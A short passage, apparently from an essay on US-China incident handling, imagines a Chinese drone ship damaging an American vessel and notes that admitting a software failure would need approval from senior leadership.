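The remaining steps are harder to fix, and the last depends mostly on political will. If the drone ship were Chinese and the damaged ship American, Washington would be the one asking for an explanation, and the Chinese officers who knew that the software had failed would need permission from the top leadership before they could say so.
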